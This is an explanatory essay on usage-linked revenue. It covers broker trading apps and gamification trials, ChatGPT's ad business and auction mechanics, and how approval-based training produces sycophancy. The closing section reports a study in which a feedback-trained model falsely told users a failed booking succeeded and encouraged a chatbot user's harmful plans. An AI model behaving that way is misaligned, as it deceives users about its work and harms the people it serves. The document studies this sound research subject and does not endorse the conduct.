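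The two studies are compatible. Inexperienced day traders usually lose money, so making trading cheaper can increase their losses. The Taiwanese traders also still paid half the tax on every extra trade. At eToro, the extra trading did not change returns before fees, so customers kept the savings. A US customer who uses a free app to buy and hold shares is probably more like eToro's customers, and one who uses it for day trading is probably more like the Taiwanese traders.

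Neither study shows that revenue linked to trading volume made anyone trade more. Brokers that charge commissions also have this kind of revenue, and they earn more of it per trade. On the typical figures given earlier, a US broker that dropped a $5 commission went from earning $5.20 on a 100-share trade to earning only the 20 cents it received in payment for order flow (PFOF). Adams, Kasten and Kelley (2024) found that PFOF changed little when discount brokers widely dropped commissions in October 2019, which suggests that the brokers absorbed the loss to stay competitive.

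At those rates, a broker needs 26 free trades to earn what it used to earn from one, so a 30 percent increase in trading falls far short of replacing the lost commissions. Dropping commissions meant brokers earned less from each stock trade they could prompt, but it also gave customers less reason to resist the prompting. It is unclear which change had more effect on how hard brokers push customers to trade. None of the experiments described below varied both the price and the app's features.

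A broker that charges no commission on stocks can still depend on trading for the rest of its income. *The platform behind the curtain* (Gregersen and Ørmen, 2024), a case study of eToro, describes platforms that earn money from their users' risky trading and from derivatives, where the platform benefits when users lose. Such a company can also use free stock trades to bring in customers for its other products.

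### Features that prompt trades

Regulators call app features designed to engage investors, such as push notifications, digital engagement practices (DEPs). Gamification is a type of DEP that borrows from games, such as by awarding points or badges or showing confetti after a trade. In a 2020 complaint, Massachusetts regulators objected to Robinhood's use of gamification. To test whether such features make people trade more, several teams built imitation trading apps and randomly assigned people to different versions.

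The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, reported one such trial in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). The OSC gave 2,430 Canadians $10,000 each in play money to invest in up to six fictitious stocks over seven simulated weeks. Participants received a fixed payment and a bonus that grew with the final value of their portfolio, so they had a reason to trade carefully. One group earned points for buying or selling, another saw a list of the most-traded stocks, and a control group had neither feature.

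The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested four features on more than 9,000 people. Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2024), in *Digital engagement practices*, describe how each worked:

- Push notifications appeared every 15 seconds with news of price movements, such as a company's recent gains, and asked whether it was time to buy or sell. They also appeared while participants worked on a separate typing task, to imitate alerts that reach people when they are not using the app.
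- A prize draw gave participants a 70 percent chance of winning points each time they bought something, and more points meant a better chance of winning £10. With about 10,000 people in the draw, the average person's chance was worth a tenth of a penny.
- Prices flashed green when they rose and red when they fell.
- A leaderboard ranked traders by their returns.

The OSC then ran a second trial with 3,509 people, reported in *Gamification Revisited*. Each participant saw one of four features: a feed of posts by fictitious traders, the number of people buying and selling each stock, the trades of a "high performing" user whom they could copy, or a leaderboard. The researchers used the first three features to promote certain stocks each week.

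| Feature | Trial | Number of trades, against control group | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for trading | Ontario, first | 39% more | No shift toward the most-traded stocks |
| List of most-traded stocks | Ontario, first | No increase | 14% more likely to trade the listed stocks |
| Push notifications | UK | 11% more | Share of trades in risky investments up 8% |
| Points and prize draw | UK | 12% more | Share of trades in risky investments up 6% |
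| Flashing prices | UK | No significant increase | |
| Leaderboard | UK | No significant increase | |
| Leaderboard | Ontario, second | 14% fewer | |
| Feed of other traders' posts | Ontario, second | 11% fewer, not significant | Share of trading in promoted stocks up 12% |
| Copying another trader | Ontario, second | No significant change | Share of trading in promoted stocks up 18% |
| Numbers of buyers and sellers | Ontario, second | No significant change | No shift toward promoted stocks |

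People traded more when the app rewarded trades or interrupted them with alerts. When the app showed them what others were doing, they tended to trade different stocks but not more often. People who could copy another trader's 22 trades made about as many trades as the control group, which averaged 18. The copied trades appear to have replaced ones they would have made anyway.

The leaderboard's effect in Ontario surprised the researchers, who had expected it to increase trading. People near the top and bottom of the rankings had traded less, and people in the middle had traded more. A leaderboard that ranks people by their returns may give the leaders a reason to leave their portfolios alone. But the OSC presents this analysis as exploratory, and the UK leaderboard had no significant effect on trading.

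The points in the first Ontario trial were worth at most 8 cents, so money can hardly explain the 39 percent increase. Some participants may have taken the points as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The UK prize draw, which rewarded only purchases and only some of the time, had an effect less than a third as large.

These trials were all short and used play money. In the second Ontario trial, the median participant took a little over 12 minutes, and the largest possible bonus was $1.10. People may be less willing to trade for points when their savings are at stake, and may tire of the points after a few weeks. But a real app can combine several features, tailor them to each customer and use them for years. The trials show that some features can increase trading, but they are a poor guide to how much a real app increases it.

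In the UK study, push notifications and the prize draw also moved a larger share of trades into risky investments, though no feature left people with significantly riskier portfolios at the end. The shift from notifications isn't very surprising, because the alerts mentioned only the medium- and high-risk investments. Women increased their trading more than men did in response to notifications and the prize draw, and people with low financial literacy responded more than others to flashing prices and the leaderboard. With so many combinations of feature and group, some differences were likely to appear by chance, so these results need confirmation.

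There is also evidence from real trading. Robinhood automatically alerts customers when a stock they own rises or falls by 5 percent during the day. Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages’ Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, compared trading in the stock just before and just after it crossed that threshold. Whatever moved the price could also have caused people to trade, so Moss adjusted for this using the trades of professional investors, who don't get Robinhood's alerts. In the 15 minutes after an alert, ordinary investors made about 25 percent more trades. A test at 4 percent, where no alert goes out, and another during Robinhood outages supported the conclusion that the alerts caused the increase.

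In absolute terms the effect was small. An alert about a price rise led to about eight extra trades on average, and an alert about a price fall led to about six. Moss estimates that 1 percent of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded it within an hour. The study measures trading over a short period, so some of these people may only have traded earlier in the day than they otherwise would have.

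The extra trades were not obviously foolish either. Customers mostly sold after a rise and bought after a fall, so the alerts didn't simply set off a rush to buy rising stocks. Moss also checked whether the balance of buying and selling predicted the stock's return over the next week, as it should if traders are well informed. It predicted returns slightly better after alerts about rises and no differently after alerts about falls. Moss concludes that the alerts had no meaningful effect, good or bad, on how informed the trading was. This finding is about ordinary investors as a group, and some individuals may still have done worse.

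Notifications may do more harm where customers can borrow. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022), cited in the OSC's review of earlier research, found that trades prompted by notifications had leverage 19 percentage points higher on average than other trades. The effect was stronger for men, younger people and less experienced investors.

Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood's "Top Mover" list also changed what people bought. The list showed the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most since the previous day's close, but left out companies worth less than $300 million. The researchers compared companies just above that cutoff with those just below it whose shares had moved about as much. Robinhood's users were more likely to buy the ones on the list. The same users could buy either, so the kind of customer Robinhood attracts can't easily explain the difference. The list also mixed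 gainers with losers, and Robinhood's users bought both heavily, while other small investors preferred gainers.

Features can also encourage better investing. In 2026 the OSC reported a third trial, in which more than 4,000 people divided $10,000 in play money among eight stocks. The apps encouraged them to diversify through a diversification score, a goal they set themselves, badges, or a leaderboard of diversification scores. According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the OSC's website for investors, all four features raised diversification, by 3.5 to 4.5 percent.

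The gain is modest, but it suggests that the effect of a game-like feature depends mostly on what the feature rewards. A broker paid for each trade has a financial reason to reward trading but little reason to reward diversification, except where customers diversify by trading more, as they did at eToro.

### Who chooses the app

Game-like trading apps may have more active customers because frequent traders prefer those apps. In *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican tried to separate this selection effect from the effect of the app itself. In their randomized online experiment, people traded on either a plain app or one with features such as confetti and achievement badges. According to Investment Executive, the participants were 31 or 32 years old on average, a typical age for users of commission-free apps.

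The game-like features raised trading volume by 5.17 percent on average. But people with lower financial literacy also tended to prefer the game-like app. Chapkovski and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the difference in trading between the two kinds of app to differences in who chooses them, and 30 percent to the features.

That division applies only to the features they tested. Confetti and badges had a much smaller effect than the points in the first Ontario trial, and an app that rewarded every trade might well account for more than 30 percent of the difference. Notifications about price trends had mixed effects in this experiment, helping participants with accurate beliefs to learn but reinforcing the mistakes of those with wrong ones.

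People also seem able to trade too much without an app encouraging them. *Do investors trade too much?* (2015) describes a laboratory market with no broker who stood to gain from trading. The best strategy was to buy early and then do nothing. Each trade cost participants money because it moved the price against them, yet first-time participants traded so much that their average profit was close to zero. Those more willing to take risks traded more and finished with less money.

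A broker is not entirely free of responsibility if its customers trade more only because its app attracts heavy traders. If its revenue depends on trading volume, it gains from attracting these traders as well as from prompting people to trade, so it may add confetti mainly to appeal to them. The way it makes money would then still have influenced the design. But customers would be no worse off if they would have traded just as much with another broker.

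About half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, according to Barber and colleagues, so many had no earlier trading habits to bring to the app. Price affects who joins. When eToro dropped its fee, it attracted new users who were younger and less experienced, with smaller accounts. If such people also respond more to alerts and prizes, free trading could make an app's features more effective just by changing who uses it.

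### What the app sells

Some products are suited to frequent trading. Crypto markets never close, so customers can trade at any hour. A contract for difference, or CFD, is a bet with a broker on how the price of something will change, usually with borrowed money, and people often open and close one within a day. An app that sells these products would have more trades per customer than an app with the same design that sells only shares and funds.

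Customers who take up one risky product may also take more risks elsewhere. *Are cryptocurrency traders pioneers or just risk-seekers?* (2019) used records from a broker whose customers could trade both stocks and crypto CFDs. When customers began trading crypto, they also made more stock trades, used more leverage and earned lower returns on their stocks. These changes were smaller when crypto prices were especially volatile, perhaps because crypto then provided enough excitement. The study can't establish that crypto caused the changes, since people may have started trading it because they were already in the mood for risk.

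The broadest evidence from real accounts comes from the FCA study *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), which used customer records from several UK trading apps, covering trades between November 2021 and November 2022. Among investors whose portfolio had exceeded £100 at some point, the median user of an app with five or more DEPs made seven times as many trades as the median user of an app with none or one.

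Users of the feature-heavy apps also earned significantly lower returns. After the researchers accounted for demographic differences, these users were 4.8 percentage points more likely than users of the apps with the fewest features to have losses of more than 2 percent of income. But virtually all of the underperformance came from crypto and CFDs, which only the feature-heavy apps in this sample sold. Users of those apps were also younger, more often male and had lower incomes. Gathergood and colleagues therefore do not claim that the features caused the heavier trading or the losses.

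The experiments give another reason to doubt that features account for most of the gap. In the FCA's trial, the two features that worked raised trading by 11 and 12 percent. If effects multiply, five features that each raised trading by 12 percent would together raise it by about 76 percent. Five that each raised it by 39 percent, as the Ontario points did, would make it about five times as high, which is still less than the sevenfold gap. Features may have stronger effects in real life than in a short trial, but much of the gap seems more likely to come from differences in customers and products.

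The study period also affects the results. Crypto prices fell steeply between November 2021 and November 2022, so people who held crypto did badly whatever app they used. In a rising market, the same customers might have come out ahead of those who held shares, though they would still have taken much more risk.

App features could still have contributed to the losses by drawing people into crypto and CFDs, as Gathergood and colleagues point out. Among investors with accounts on apps that offered both, 38 percent held at least nine-tenths of their portfolio in crypto and CFDs, a lot of risk for an ordinary saver. The FCA's trial offers only weak support for this explanation, because notifications and prizes shifted people's trades toward risky investments without making their final portfolios significantly riskier. The trial also used imaginary companies and funds, and did not test whether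 an alert can lead a share buyer to try crypto.

The researchers built an experimental index of potentially problematic engagement, modeled on gambling research, to identify elevated or erratic trading. In the FCA's records, users of the feature-heavy apps were almost twice as likely as other users to show signs of it. Those who did had lower returns and more large losses, even after the researchers accounted for crypto and CFDs. However, people prone to this behavior may choose feature-heavy apps.

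### What the extra trading cost

The classic evidence that frequent trading lowers people's returns comes from a time when trading was expensive. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (Barber and Odean, 2000) studied households with accounts at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9 percent a year, while the average household earned about 16 percent and the households that traded most earned 11.4 percent. Trading costs accounted for most of the shortfall. Some of this pattern has persisted as costs have fallen. The investment writer Klement notes that among eToro's customers, returns after fees were negative for the most active traders.

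With no commission, a trade costs much less, but customers still pay the spread. In the trading experiment by Schwarz, Barber and colleagues described earlier, buying and selling a stock through Robinhood cost 0.31 percent on average. At that cost, someone who replaces their portfolio every month loses about 3.7 percent of it a year. If a feature led this person to trade 39 percent more, the loss would rise to about 5.2 percent. Someone who replaces their portfolio once a year loses 0.3 percent, and the same increase would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. So a feature that prompts trading mostly hurts people who already trade heavily, as long as the trades it prompts are no worse than their usual ones.

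Stocks that Robinhood users rushed to buy did poorly afterward, on average. Barber and colleagues tracked how many Robinhood users held each stock from May 2018 to August 2020, and picked out the roughly ten stocks a day with the sharpest percentage jump in holders. Over the next 20 trading days, these stocks returned an average of 4.7 percent less than would be expected of comparable stocks. Larger jumps were followed by larger shortfalls. When the number of holders grew by at least 10 percent in a day, the shortfall over the following month averaged 1.8 percent. In the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750 percent, the shortfall averaged 19.6 percent.

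The losses probably occurred because a crowd of buyers pushed the price too high and it then fell back. They occurred only in companies worth less than $1 billion, whose prices are easier for small investors to move. Robinhood's users also crowded into the same stocks more than other small investors did. Ten stocks accounted for 35 percent of their net buying, compared with 24 percent for small investors in general.

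The app was only part of the cause. Seventy-three percent of the rushes coincided with heavy buying by small investors in general, many of whom presumably read the same news and online forums. Lists of top movers also may not always hurt the people who see them. The OSC's review cites a study of customers of two German banks in which prominently placed lists did not appear to affect returns. Those customers were 45 years old on average and had been investing for nine years.

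The 4.7 percent figure also does not measure what the typical Robinhood customer lost. Barber and colleagues found that the performance of Robinhood users' combined stock holdings was not reliably different from what standard benchmarks would predict. Most of the users' money was in stocks outside the rushes, so the losses fell mainly on people who joined them. This measure excludes options, where losses can be much larger.

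As Tenev told Congress, the harm also depends on what a customer would have done without the app. Most people who start investing because trading is free can expect to gain if they buy a broad range of stocks and hold them long enough. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that some users of feature-heavy apps might otherwise have gambled online, where people lose money much faster. Even a badly designed trading app could be an improvement for them, but it would be a costly mistake for someone who would otherwise have left the money in an index fund. Account records don't show what each customer would have done otherwise.

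## How free AI is funded, and who gains from more use

The argument's first premise is that someone pays the developer more when users do more of something. This is clearly true of a broker that takes payment for order flow (PFOF), but it varies among AI assistants. Some carry ads, some supply information that helps sell ads elsewhere, and some earn nothing from a free user who never upgrades.

### Which assistants carry ads

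OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026, and Microsoft sells ads in formats it designed for its Copilot assistant. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads they see across its apps. Meta therefore gains more from learning something new about a person, such as a plan to move house, than from a longer chat about that plan.

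Google shows ads with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and uses both the search query and the summary to choose the ads. Its Gemini app, a separate product, has free and paid versions. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in the app. Elon Musk's Grok is available inside the social network X, which sells ads. In August 2025, Musk told advertisers that X would put ads in Grok's answers.

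Anthropic has gone furthest in ruling out ads. According to WrittenlyHub's *OpenAI Called Ads a Last Resort*, it ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called dishonest. Anthropic earns its money from subscribers and from businesses that pay for access to its models. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where people chat with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character, have also long sold subscriptions. Their subscription income doesn't depend directly on long conversations, but a user who feels attached to a companion is presumably more likely to keep paying.

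### ChatGPT's first year of ads

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The same day, it brought ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription, to the United States. Ads appear on the free plan and Go, but not on the more expensive plans. OpenAI does not show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are.

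The test began in the US on February 9, and the table shows how the business grew from there. A run rate is the revenue from a recent period, such as a quarter or a single day, scaled up to a full year.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | over 600 | 1 |
| End of August | $1 billion | about 20,000 | over 40 |
| Autumn, before the holiday season | $2 billion | over 100,000 | 83 or 89 |
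| After Cyber Monday, November 30 | $3 billion | | |

The March figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026), which adds that the ads had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users. An annual run rate of $100 million is about $2 million a week. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) instead reported that OpenAI had already taken in $100 million in six weeks, which would be nearly nine times as much per week.

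OpenAI reported the August run rate in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The advertiser counts for August and autumn come from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. That article puts the new total at 83 countries, but adding 26 to the 63 it gives for September makes 89.

The two latest run rates come from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion may be a seasonal peak, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days for online shopping. The earlier $2 billion is the safer figure, but this section uses $3 billion because it makes the strongest case that ads matter.

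In early December, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as OpenAI's own research acknowledges.

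### How an ad is chosen, and what the advertiser pays for

To advertise on ChatGPT, a company writes an ad, describes the kinds of conversation it would suit and sets the most it will pay. When a user's conversation relates to something for sale, a custom language model uses several turns of the chat to interpret what they want and helps run an auction among the ads that fit (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). If the user has left ad personalization on, the system can also draw on their other use of ChatGPT. The winning ad appears below the answer.

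OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the standard version, the system multiplies each bid by the chance that the user will click. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 a click and its ad has a 1 percent chance of being clicked, while another bids $3 and its ad has a 2 percent chance. Showing the first ad is worth 5 cents on average and showing the second is worth 6 cents, so the second wins. The second company then pays $2.50 a click, just enough to match the first ad's 5 cents.

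Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. At launch, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand views (6 cents each) and required a $200,000 commitment, according to PPC Land. By April the price had reportedly fallen to between $15 and $40 per thousand (1.5 to 4 cents each), depending on the type of product, according to The Keyword.

OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. The State of Brand, citing Adweek, reports that users clicked on about 0.91 percent of the ads, compared with roughly 6.4 percent for Google search. At a 0.91 percent click rate, those bids are worth about 2.7 to 4.6 cents per view, and OpenAI would receive somewhat less because the winner usually pays less than its bid. The two methods therefore bring in similar sums but reward different behavior.

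When advertisers pay per view, longer chats earn more because each answer is another place for an ad. When they pay per click, answers that leave people wanting to buy something earn more. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT whether to replace a three-year-old laptop. They are unlikely to click an ad if it answers that the laptop will do for another year, and more likely to if it answers that new ones are much faster. OpenAI earns money from the click whichever computer company wins the ad auction. A model could therefore steer people toward spending without favoring any sponsor, even if it has no information about who the sponsors are.

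Advertisers can also ask the system to find users who are likely to buy or take another step, such as signing up. When OpenAI bills for this by the click, it earns nothing extra from a sale. But advertisers will presumably bid more for clicks that lead to sales, so OpenAI still has an incentive to steer users toward buying.

By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. The ads therefore give less reason to prolong conversations than they did in February, and more reason to steer them toward shopping. Brokers have a similar incentive to steer customers toward options trading.

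Most conversations have little to do with shopping. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* reports OpenAI's estimate that 20 percent of weekly users show commercial intent, meaning they are considering a purchase. OpenAI also keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, which at launch included health, mental health and politics. A lonely person who confides in ChatGPT for hours may therefore see no ads. Ads don't directly reward long conversations like this, which are among those critics worry about most. They might reward them indirectly if the person gets into the habit of asking ChatGPT about everything, including what to buy.

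### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI published five principles with its January announcement:

- **Mission alignment.** Advertising supports the company's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence.** Ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimizes for what is most helpful to the user. It labels ads and keeps them separate.
- **Conversation privacy.** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
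- **Choice and control.** Users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- **Long-term value.** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The privacy principle does not stop OpenAI's own system from reading a conversation to match an ad to it. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

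The promise about time spent directly addresses the worry about long conversations, but it doesn't mention the number of messages, return visits or clicks. Most campaigns now aim at clicks or sales, so the promise restrains OpenAI where there is less money to be made. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), which restated the principles at the February launch, left out the sentence about time. Its passage on long-term value described how ads help people discover products. This was probably not a retraction, because the post refers to the principles already published, but the commitment would be firmer if OpenAI repeated it whenever it described how the ads work.

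Answer independence is easier to promise when ads appear in a box under the answer. OpenAI's January mock-ups also included an ad for holiday cottages with a button that opened a chat with the cottage company. Willison (2026), commenting on *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, presumed that the advertiser could influence the answers in such a chat as much as it liked. OpenAI has since enlisted Smartly, an advertising technology company, to work on ads that reply to users. Someone talking to an advertiser's chatbot inside ChatGPT might confuse the two, even if the chat is labeled. A later section describes experiments on whether payment changes what models recommend.

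In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring about how users feel, but they could trust a biased answer as much as a fair one.

### Ads are a small part of OpenAI's income

OpenAI's $3 billion ad run rate, divided by 1.2 billion weekly users, comes to $2.50 per user a year. A Go subscription costs $96 a year in the US, as much as ads bring in from 38 average users. If 2.6 percent of users subscribed at that price, OpenAI would earn as much from Go as it does from all its ads.

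The average includes many people who never see an ad, such as children and subscribers to the more expensive plans. If all the money came from the 20 percent of users who show commercial intent, each would bring in $12.50 a year, which is still about an eighth of the yearly price of a Go subscription.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's total run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Ads made up about 4 percent of this before the holidays and about 6 percent after Cyber Monday. Their share of the year's actual revenue will be smaller, because they started from nothing in February. If the ad run rate rose steadily between the published figures and stays at $3 billion through December, ads will bring in a little under $1 billion in 2026. That would be between 2 and 3 percent of the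 roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI has projected for the year.

Robinhood, by comparison, gets most of its revenue from customers' trades. OpenAI has much less to lose by giving up some ad revenue to protect its subscriptions.

Digiday reports that OpenAI aims to make $100 billion from ads in 2030. With today's audience, this would mean about $83 per user a year, 33 times the current figure and not far below the price of ChatGPT Go. Some of the growth could come from a larger audience, but most would have to come from showing more ads, charging more for them or getting more people to click.

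OpenAI is also under more pressure to earn money soon. It plans to go public in 2027 and expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to Forlini. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base.

### What one more message earns or costs

The computing cost of an answer varies greatly with the model, the length of the answer and how much reasoning the model does first. Brokerage has no real counterpart to this cost. Suppose an ordinary answer costs 0.2 cents, an ad earns 3 cents a view, and one in ten answers in conversations about shopping carries an ad. The 3 cents is in line with the prices above, and the other two numbers are invented.

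| Source of funding | Extra income from one message (cents) | Cost (cents) | Immediate gain or loss (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads, in a chat about shopping | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Ads, in a chat on a subject without ads | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Flat subscription | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Metered use, at 0.5 cents a message | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Investors' money | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

With these numbers, an ad-funded developer gains from longer conversations about shopping and loses from longer conversations about most other things. If the answer took more reasoning and cost 2 cents, the developer would lose money even on the shopping chat. Ads bring in $2.50 a year from the average user, which would pay for 1,250 answers at 0.2 cents each, or about 24 a week. At 2 cents each, it would pay for two or three a week.

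OpenAI's terms suggest that it regards free messages as a cost. At the launch, it let people on the free plan refuse ads if they accepted fewer messages a day. If free messages made money without ads, OpenAI would have no obvious reason to limit them. The company also limits how much text the model can take in at once for free users. Willison noted in January that this limit was about 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) on the free plan, compared with 128,000 on Pro.

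With a flat subscription, the most profitable customers pay every month and rarely use the product, but people who rarely use a product tend to cancel it. The developer therefore wants customers to use the product enough to renew, and gains nothing directly from further use. Similarly, if a free plan is designed to win subscribers, the developer wants people to use it enough to upgrade. Users who keep reaching the message cap may do so, but those who never come close to it have little reason to.

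Metered pricing ties revenue to use most directly, because customers pay for the amount they use. OpenAI sells developers and businesses access to its models this way. The charge also gives customers a reason to limit their use. A model that writes three paragraphs where one would do may earn its developer more, at least until the customer notices the higher cost.

Investors value a large, active user base, so a company may find it worthwhile to lose money on each message for a time. OpenAI's reported shift toward short-term revenue suggests that it now benefits less from investors' interest in user numbers and activity, which would give it less reason to encourage use that brings in no advertising or subscription revenue.

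So the first premise holds only partly for ChatGPT's ads, because it depends on what people talk about. It holds more fully for metered products. It is weakest for a free assistant with no ads, such as Claude's free plan, where each extra message costs the developer money, which it can justify only by the chance of a later subscription or some other indirect benefit.

### A model of quality, ads and price

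More ads on a cheap plan bring in money but make the plan less useful. Improving the plan attracts more people but also gives subscribers on more expensive plans a reason to downgrade. *Monetizing Intelligence* models these tradeoffs mathematically for a platform with no competitors.

Users in the model differ in how much they value good answers. A number θ between 0 and 1 measures this, with users spread evenly across the range. The platform doesn't know any individual's θ, so it offers a menu of plans and lets people choose. Each plan has a quality *q*, an amount of advertising α between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. A user's benefit from a plan is

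θ × *q* × (1 − δα) − *T*

where δ is the share of the quality that a full load of ads destroys, whether by making the advice worse, by making people trust it less or by leading them to withhold information. The platform's profit from that user is

*T* + λ*q*α + *r*(α − α²/2) − *q*²/2

The last term is the cost of computing, which rises faster than quality. The two middle terms are ad revenue. The part governed by *r* doesn't depend on quality, while the part governed by λ grows with it, because a more capable assistant should be better at working out what a user might buy. The main results assume that λ + *r* is less than δ, so the platform prefers to keep its most demanding customers free of ads.

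To see what the platform would do, suppose that ads destroy half the quality (δ = 0.5), and that λ is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1. If it could sell only subscriptions, the platform would provide nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. They would pay too little, and a decent cheap plan would tempt better-paying customers to switch down. When it can also sell ads, the formulas divide users into four groups:

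- The bottom 30 percent still get nothing useful.
- The next 40 percent get useful service with a full load of ads.
- About 14 percent get service with fewer ads.
- The top 16 percent get service without ads, at the same quality as before.

Ads therefore extend useful service to another 20 percent of users. Everyone who gets a full load of ads is better off than under subscriptions alone, while everyone with a higher θ is worse off. For example, a user with a θ of 0.75 would get a quality of 0.5 under subscriptions alone. With ads, this user gets 0.46, which the ads reduce to an effective 0.28. The price also falls, but not by enough to make up for the lower quality.

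Ad-free subscribers also lose, although their service hasn't changed. The plans just below theirs have become less attractive, so the platform can charge these subscribers more before they switch to a cheaper plan. In this example, the most demanding user pays 0.775 for service that would have cost 0.75 without ads.

*Monetizing Intelligence* also finds that a moderate limit on ads can be better for users as a whole than no limit or a ban, since a ban removes the money that pays for the lowest tier of service. When computing gets cheaper, the platform improves its service and shows fewer ads. Its ad revenue can still rise if computing gets cheap enough, because better service makes the remaining ads more valuable.

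The model supports OpenAI's claim that ads can widen access, but it fits the Go plan better than the free plan. In the model, users pay at least a little for any useful service that carries ads, and the only free plan has a quality of zero. Real free plans are much better, perhaps because companies are competing for users or hoping to sell them something later. The model leaves out competition. It also assumes that the platform commits to its menu of plans in advance, while a real company can attract people with a generous plan and add more ads once they depend on it.

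*Monetizing Intelligence* also assumes that better answers raise ad revenue, but acknowledges that the practices of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI motivate this assumption without proving it. If advertisers gain more from answers that please people or make them want to buy, a platform could raise its revenue without improving its service. Users in the paper's model would notice the difference because they know how useful each plan is to them and choose accordingly, but real users may prefer a flattering answer and never find out that it was worse.

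## Sycophancy: how users' approval shapes the model

A developer can tell whether a user clicked thumbs-up on an answer and whether they came back the next day, but it can't easily tell whether the answer was good for them. Ratings and return visits can both influence the next version of the model. If users approve of flattery, this process can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the company wants one.

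### How approval gets into the model

Some approval data comes from paid raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to write more answers like the ones raters picked. Raters are supposed to reward accuracy, but checking facts is slow and an agreeable answer is easy to like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier research in which preference data sometimes favored answers that agreed with the user, even when they were no more truthful.

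Developers can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is attractive because the clicks are free, training on them can increase use of the product, and they help the developer adapt answers to individual tastes. But users are often judging answers about their own business plans and quarrels, so they have more reason than a paid rater to enjoy praise. Users also tell the model about themselves, whereas it usually has no information about a rater. Training on users' clicks can therefore teach the model what pleases particular kinds of people.

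Users' approval can also shape the model without being used in training, when a company releases whichever version people used most in live tests and that version happens to flatter them.

Some invented numbers show how a small change in training can tip a model into flattery. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. The reward is

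quality + *w* × approval

where *w* is the weight that the developer gives to approval. If *w* is 0.4, the candid answer earns 1.00 and the flattering one 0.96, so training favors candor. If *w* is 0.6, the candid answer earns 1.10 and the flattering one 1.14. Flattery wins once *w* exceeds 0.5.

The developer can also cross this threshold without changing *w*. Suppose *w* stays at 0.4, but the developer reduces the weight on quality from 1 to 0.7 to make room for other reward signals. If the new signals are equal for both answers, the candid answer now scores 0.76 from quality and approval, and the flattering one scores 0.78.

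But tact can earn approval too. An equally candid but more tactful answer might score 0.8 on both measures, and the flattering answer would then win only if *w* exceeded 2. So training on approval does the most damage when people dislike the substance of an honest answer, however tactfully it is put.

### An early warning from simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested how far this process could go. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models.

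In one setting, the simulated user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to respond badly when told about an error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it supported them. The model came to encourage them. Both behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

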